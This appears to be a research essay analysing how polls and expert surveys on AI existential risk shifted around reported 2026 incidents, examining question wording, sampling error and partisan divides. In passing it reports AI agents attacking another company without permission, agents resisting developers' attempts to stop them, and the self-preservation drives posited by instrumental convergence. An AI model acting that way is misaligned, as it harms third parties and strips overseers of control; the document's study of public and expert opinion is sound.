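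This calculation assumes simple random samples. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and it weights their answers so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.8 points for its spring 2026 survey of 1,099 people, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample of that size. If the earlier polls lost as much precision, the fall was about 3.0 standard errors, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

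Concern fell in 2024 and had returned to roughly its original level before the agent incidents. None of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern well. Growing AI capability doesn't explain the fall, because AI systems became more capable throughout. Expert warnings fit the fall better, because the open letters of 2023 were no longer news by late 2024. But concern recovered most between March and June 2025, soon after the Paris summit, when governments were turning away from the subject. Visible harm doesn't easily explain the recovery either, because it came before newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025, and a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

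Concern about extinction may partly depend on how people feel about AI in general. Between late 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47%. Both that share and concern about extinction then changed little. Four pairs of readings are too few to establish a link, but someone who has come to dislike AI because of fake videos or job losses might also tell a pollster that they are worried about extinction, without having thought much about it. In that case, visible harms could raise reported worry about extinction with almost no change in belief in the risk.

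In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If about a quarter of Americans are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, the 19-point rise among liberals would have added about 5 points to the national figure, bringing it to around 50%, slightly above the previous record for this question.

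### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

Polls about AI in general show little net change since 2023. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and June 2026. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. YouGov's results on extinction followed roughly the same path, dipping and then returning to about where they started.

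Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* does show an increase in worry, with 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, 7 points more than two years earlier. Fox asked voters how worried they were, while Pew asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much more worried without changing their answer to Pew.

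In Britain, the clearest jump came in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial…* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly after six years of tracking. YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, not to any harm.

British opinion was already gloomy before the agent incidents. King's College London (2026) found in April that 41% of 2,000 people were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about AI that September, so, as with most of the American polls that month, nobody can tell how much of the worry was there before the warnings.

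### Why the autumn figures look so high

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

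An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post produced a much lower number. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using a panel that it recruits at random. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, before the incidents. The survey, conducted for the magazine The Argument, found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Its questions differ so much from those behind the 63% and 73% figures that comparing the results gives almost no evidence about whether belief rose.

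| What people had to say to count | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | July 2023 | About 75% |
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | Spring 2026 | 45% |
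| The risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity is significant, or it is almost certain to | September 2026 | 37% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | October 2026 | 33% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Early summer 2026 | 27% |

The word "could" makes a large difference to poll results. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), the source of the July 2023 figure, describes a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution about AI. About three in four Democrats and Republicans agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In the same year, YouGov found that only 43% to 46% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. This gap of about 30 points existed long before any AI agent attacked a company. In 2026, Quinnipiac's figure was 28 points higher than the one YouGov had found in the spring.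 Differences in wording could account for that whole gap without any change in opinion.

Part of the gap comes from how pollsters treat people without an opinion. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% of people chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 55% were concerned in YouGov's survey (45 ÷ 82) and 74% in Quinnipiac's (73 ÷ 98). Leaving out people without an opinion therefore reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20.

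"Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people can worry about an outcome they think is very unlikely. Politico avoided this problem by asking how large the risk is, but it set no time limit. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years could answer "almost certain" and see no reason to act now.

Some people also seem to answer without thinking through the implications. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would do it. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The 4-point difference could be chance, but if it is real, naming AI makes the danger easier to imagine. Either way, people appear to have had AI in mind when YouGov asked about technology in general.

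### The incidents and the warnings

The attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, but most of the new polls came after AI executives and researchers gave warnings in September. A poll taken in August could help show whether the attack or the warnings changed opinion. Concern should already have risen by then if the attack changed opinion, whereas most of the rise should have come in September if the warnings mattered more.

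Reuters/Ipsos asked one question in both August and September, about AI's effect on society rather than extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent serious disaster* reports that the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the rise was about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large about one time in nine.

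The September warnings explain the small rise slightly better than the July incidents do, but the rise is also consistent with neither having had any effect. The two are also hard to separate by timing, because new details of the attack on Hugging Face were still emerging in mid-September.

Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question in March and September, a period that includes both the incidents and the warnings. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. This is evidence against the idea that the summer turned the public against AI in general. It doesn't rule out a change in views of existential risk, because a person could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life worse.

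Far more people seem to have noticed AI companies' calls for a slowdown than the attack on Hugging Face. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed coverage of the calls. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the attack, so it could not have directly changed their minds. This comparison is rough, because focus groups are small and people often exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

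The incidents could still have influenced the public indirectly, if they alarmed people inside AI companies, who then alarmed everyone else. Quinnipiac introduces its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which refers to both the harm and the warnings about it. If the influence was indirect, the prediction would be partly right, because harm would have started the process, but only experts would have needed to understand what the harm meant. The prediction would have failed if those experts had kept quiet.

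Executives are imperfect messengers, though. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Yet such warnings should be more convincing than ordinary advertising, because the leaders stand to lose money by giving them.

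### Support for slowing down

Most Americans who have an opinion want AI development to slow down, but this was already true in 2023. In a poll Axios reported that July, 72% of voters preferred to slow development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Figures from 2026 vary widely around that level.

- In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough already and companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue.
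- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.
- Quinnipiac offered four options. Of these, 30% of people chose stopping work on powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.
- In October, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while 27% thought the pace was about right.

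The options each poll offered explain much of this variation. When Politico gave people only the choice between pausing and continuing, almost half chose a pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, more people chose that than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

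Some questions mention a possible downside, but never one that would clearly fall on the respondent. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% disagreed. Like the support for a pause in 2023, these answers are weak evidence of whether people would accept action that made them worse off.

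### Worry without priority

In The Argument's early summer survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. So more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely considered two other issues more important.

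Even the few voters who gave AI priority mostly had reasons other than extinction. If 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues and only about 2% both did so and thought extinction likely, then roughly two-thirds of those who gave AI priority did not think extinction likely. Rounding makes this fraction uncertain, but people could clearly come to care more about AI without caring more about existential risk.

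People may say that extinction is likely without really believing it, much as they might say that politicians are all crooks. Others may think it will happen long after they are dead, or may believe it but see nothing useful to do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about its October poll, brought up the film *Terminator* but said that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also said there was nothing he could do to control AI's future.

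AI also ranks low when people have to choose among extinction threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI came fifth with 16%, barely ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Two months earlier, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Many of them presumably considered other causes more likely.

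The figure is lower still when people have to think of AI unprompted. Researchers asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. This probably measures salience better than any question that mentions AI first, because voters don't usually have a survey question to remind them of the danger.

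All of these comparisons come from before the autumn of 2026, so AI may have moved up the list since then. In the October ABC poll, extinction was still the danger that the fewest people rated as a high risk. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). The Associated Press and NORC found that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. People could call every goal important, just as the audience at the Harvard event could call more than one problem a global priority.

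Votes would be better evidence than polls of how much priority people give AI, because voters have to weigh it against other issues. But the midterm elections on 3 November 2026 are a poor test of concern about extinction. In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, which left many worried voters without an obvious party to vote for. Campaign arguments about AI are also largely about data centres. A candidate who wins by opposing a data centre may have benefited from anger about noise, so the win would not show that voters were worried about existential risk. Researchers would need to ask voters soon after the election whether fear of losing control of AI had affected their choice.

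### A growing gap between left and right

In 2023 and 2024, Democrats and Republicans gave pollsters much the same answers about AI. By autumn 2026 they usually did not.

| Date | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% | About 75% |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race* | 42% | 45% |
| June 2024 | Prefer a careful approach to racing ahead | 75% | 75% |
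| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race* | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity† | 70% | 60% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

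*Liberals and conservatives. †People who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024. The other rows compare Democrats and Republicans.*

The June 2024 figures come from TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, which describes another poll for the AI Policy Institute. The poll's wording probably contributed to the agreement, since it defined the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which appeals to voters of both parties. The gap in views on how serious AI's risks are comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

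Most of these rows compare different questions, so they can't show by themselves that a gap has opened. But YouGov did ask liberals and conservatives the same question in its series on extinction, and the 19-point rise in worry among liberals is too large to be chance. Even if YouGov had asked only 300 liberals each time, the rise would be more than four standard errors, or more than three after allowing for weighting. Conservatives' answers hardly changed, so the gap opened because liberals became more worried.

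An August 2025 YouGov poll seems to show the opposite, but the result reflects the parties' views on climate change more than their views on AI. YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also more likely to choose pandemics. Because people could pick only three causes, Democrats had fewer picks left for AI.

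The September polls still differ on how wide the partisan gap is. CBS found that views on AI did not closely follow age or party. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The two groups differed mainly in the next category, a significant risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Gaps tend to be wider over whether the danger is "high" or "very serious" than over whether there is any. Many Republicans therefore seem to accept that AI could be dangerous but to think Democrats exaggerate the problem.

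The gap began to form before the July incidents and the September warnings. Fox News found in December 2025 that worry about AI had risen by 13 points among liberals in two years, nearly twice the rise among voters as a whole. By March 2026, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end the human race. Liberals may have grown more distrustful of the AI industry because President Trump has embraced it since returning to office. Conservatives have heard conflicting cues, since Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" while his ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action on AI.

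The incidents and warnings were national news, yet conservatives were no more worried in September 2026 than in 2023. Similarly, wildfires in California raised support for environmental measures in Democratic areas but not in strongly Republican ones, and concern about climate change rose among Democrats but stayed flat among Republicans. The comparison with climate change has limits, because 44% of conservatives are concerned about extinction from AI, nearly twice the share of Republicans who consider climate change a major threat.

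Republicans also remain open to regulation. In the ABC poll, 54% of them thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, as did 80% of Democrats. Republicans are divided on Trump's handling of AI. Of those who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

Voters may be starting to associate AI with one party. In April 2026, Americans were about equally likely to trust Democrats and Republicans on AI. By October, Democrats led 26% to 19%. If that lead grows, Democratic politicians will have more reason to campaign on AI risk, and further incidents may be less likely to persuade Republican voters.

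## What surveys of AI experts show

If incidents influence the public by alarming experts first, it matters whether the events of 2026 changed what experts believe. AI researchers completed the largest surveys before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the results show only what experts believed before the attack and how much earlier developments had changed their views.

### Four editions of one survey

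Katja Grace has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, polling people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, the research project she leads, calls it the largest and longest-running survey of its kind. Since 2022 she has asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2016 she asked only how likely human-level AI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction.

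| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (different question) | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | – |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

Grace's team invited 19,874 people to take the newest edition of its survey and got 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

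The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small movement was enough to push the median from one round number to the next. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51%.

The mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. If answers had a standard deviation of about 24 points, the rise is between 1.7 and 2.3 standard errors, depending on how many of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question were asked this version. Researchers probably became slightly more pessimistic, unless a more pessimistic group happened to reply in 2024.

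Experts also reacted to ChatGPT differently from the public. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 12 years closer, but their median estimate of existential risk stayed at 5%. Over the same period, the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival jumped. By December 2024, the experts' median risk estimate had risen, while Americans' concern about extinction was at its lowest in YouGov's series. No large AI accident explains the experts' shorter timelines or their higher risk estimate.

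AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers in September 2026, during the public argument over the July attack. Portfolio pointed out that they were more than 18 months old, but the 10% figure has been used in that argument. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cited it as the typical view of AI researchers. A listener could easily think the researchers gave that figure in response to the attack.

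Experts' answers also vary widely around the typical view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. In December 2024, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI experts can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. That seems right about policy, but it doesn't help us tell whether the experts' beliefs have changed.

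### Wording and who replies

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions were identical to those in the two earlier editions, which makes the series more useful than most polls. The answers are still sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four questions about extreme outcomes in 2023. The median was 5% on most of them but 10% on one, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Changing the question therefore had as large an effect as the rise from 2023 to 2024.

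Timeline questions have the same problem. In 2024 the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

A low response rate could make the survey overstate concern if worried researchers are more willing to reply. If researchers who would give a risk of at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, about 34% of those invited would hold that view, rather than the 51% in the survey. That would be a large error, but the concern would still be common. Grace's team found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits such as seniority and region, but nobody can check the opinions of people who never answered. The sample also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences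 where Grace's team finds people to survey.

People also choose their field, and someone who thinks AI research is likely to kill everyone may avoid it or may do it to make AI safer. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That estimate reflects who attends such a summit more than the size of the risk.

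A researcher who gives a high estimate of the chance of extinction may still worry more about something else. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", the answers were mostly about things other than extinction, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The team concluded that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public. This result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation first, just as most voters who think extinction likely rank two other issues above AI. Optimists can also give high estimates. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought human-level AI was more likely to have good results than bad, and nearly half of them gave extinction or something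 similar at least a 5% chance.

### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts to find out why their estimates differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that Field was also on.

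*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. The paper defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about.

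Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can always turn off if it misbehaves, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster tended to know less about safety research. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the argument that almost any aim gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on. Belief that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off differed most between experts who knew about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and those who didn't. Among experts who knew that concept at least fairly well, 15% held this belief, compared with 41% of the rest.

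Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Much of that correlation could come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. Some people may also become worried first and then read about safety.

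He also ran a small experiment. Each participant rated nine statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings.

- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine* summarises the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is an older warning, mostly about other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a vivid account of the near future.

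The fourth text, which Field used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Their views shifted slightly towards concern overall, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

Field takes this as a sign that experts resist changing their worldview, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1 point (2.8 × 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 22)). The headlines in the Zurich experiments shifted the public's answers by about a quarter of that. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes smaller effects somewhat easier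 to detect, but Field could still have missed an effect the size Hoes and Gilardi found.

None of his texts described an incident, either. In his survey, 35% of the experts believed that people can always turn AI off. An agent that fights its developers' attempts to stop it would directly contradict that belief, and the experts would not need to know any jargon to see this. Asking whether people can always turn AI off again would be a better test of whether the incidents of 2026 changed experts' views than asking for another estimate of the probability of extinction.

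### Why forecasters disagree

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

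| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom row is for mass death by 2100, given rapid progress, whereas the 10% in Grace's survey has no deadline and includes disempowerment without any deaths.

Some of the panel's optimists expect smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. Because their low forecasts already assume such rules, they should become more worried if an alarming incident passes without a serious government response. If governments respond with strict rules, these forecasters might become less worried. A fall in experts' estimates after an incident would therefore not necessarily mean that they had failed to take it seriously.

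The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 35% for the public. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance of one by then (0.62 × 0.25). Such a disaster should change experts' minds less than the public's, because more experts expect it.

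The institute had already tested whether argument or evidence could bring the two sides together. In 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12%. The two groups read and debated each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Neither group moved much towards the other, so a lack of effort or unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the gap.

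The 22 participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the argument. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

This counts against the prediction that visible harms will persuade people, but less than it seems to. The 1 point is an average over the report appearing and not appearing. If the report had a 10% chance of appearing and would close the gap by 10 points, and its absence changed almost nothing, the average would also be about 1 point. So people could still change their minds a lot after an event that few of them expected. The participants were also guessing how they would react, and people may be bad at this. Still, they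 had spent weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds, and they didn't expect to find much by 2030.

The two groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do so much damage. Sceptics can still expect fast progress in the near term. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Someone who already expects highly capable AI agents within two years, and is not worried by them, may see little reason to change their mind when an agent misbehaves.

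### What individual scientists say

In autumn 2026 several researchers at AI companies published their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they cover different time periods and conditions.

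Irving's estimate comes from video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10% and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the videos, recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The series shows that serious concern exists inside the companies, but not how common it is or whether it grew after July.

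A joint paper in September on AI that improves itself with little human help had better-known signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that they called on politicians to oversee such AI. This concern predates the incidents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and describe the same expectation, that AI will take over AI research and each advance will speed up the next. The attack on Hugging Face may have added to the joint paper's urgency, but the paper's main argument is about capability.

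Paul Christiano may be a better example of an expert whose view has changed. In the September warning that Semafor reported, he said he "now" saw a meaningful risk in the very near term, which suggests he had become more worried about how soon people could lose control of AI. But either the incidents or the rapid gains in what AI agents could do over the preceding year could have made him more worried.

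Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known sceptic, has not changed his mind. He thinks warnings of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, and he told TVW that the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling the AI through which people get their information. In 2024 he said that before anyone urgently tries to control AI much smarter than humans, someone should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. By that standard, he should change his mind in response to a new kind of AI rather than to damage done by the existing kind.

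Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level AI, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A sceptic like Marcus can treat an agent's misbehaviour as more proof that the technology is unreliable. He might want stricter rules without thinking extinction any more likely, like the conservatives in Engagious' July groups who supported regulation without being convinced of catastrophe.

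Other sceptics want a different kind of evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. This is a reasonable demand, though it is easier to meet for the steps towards a catastrophe than for extinction itself. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of those steps. He says that making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right, so most attempts would fail. An AI system that ran a difficult laboratory procedure from start to finish without expert help would answer his objection, but one that hacked another company would not.

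### Surveys taken after the incidents

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In December 2024, 51% of respondents in Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The questions and samples differ, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the lower figure isn't evidence that concern fell. But the figure would probably have been higher if the incidents had made most researchers much more pessimistic.

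Cybernews also asked about the main danger of the next ten years. Malicious use by people was chosen by 38%, economic and political effects by 28%, and AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend by a smaller share. The survey came less than three months after a company's agents attacked another company without permission. But Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Alliancy adds that another 16% wanted a temporary halt.

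The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts that autumn about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number. Researchers were just as divided before the incidents.

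IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on an American think tank's survey of national security leaders. The survey closed before the incidents, but the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said she was sure they would have influenced the results. She may be right, but checking would require asking the same people again.

No published survey appears to have asked the same experts the same question about existential risk before and after an AI incident. The Forecasting Research Institute is in the best position to do so, because its panel gave forecasts of catastrophe only weeks before the July attack. If it repeats the questions, it should also ask panellists how they expect governments to respond. Otherwise, a forecaster whose estimate stayed the same because they fear AI more but also expect stricter rules could seem to have ignored the attack.

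## Whether job losses, chatbot harms and data centres feed the same concern

Most of the harm that people blame on AI does not resemble a system escaping human control. A translator who has lost work, a parent whose child confided in a chatbot, and a villager living beside a data centre (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services) may share only a dislike of AI. Their complaints could combine into a general alarm that makes existential risk easier to believe in, or they could stay separate, so that people stop worrying about AI once their own complaint is resolved.

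### Worries that go together

People who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that all 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, including the 15 that involved superintelligence. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of that size, differences in one concern account for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in another.

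Travis M. gives a second reason to think that people have an overall level of concern about AI: a single statistical factor accounts for about half the variation in all 16 answers. But this is nearly the same evidence as the correlation between the answers. If all 16 had a correlation of 0.48 with each other, one factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

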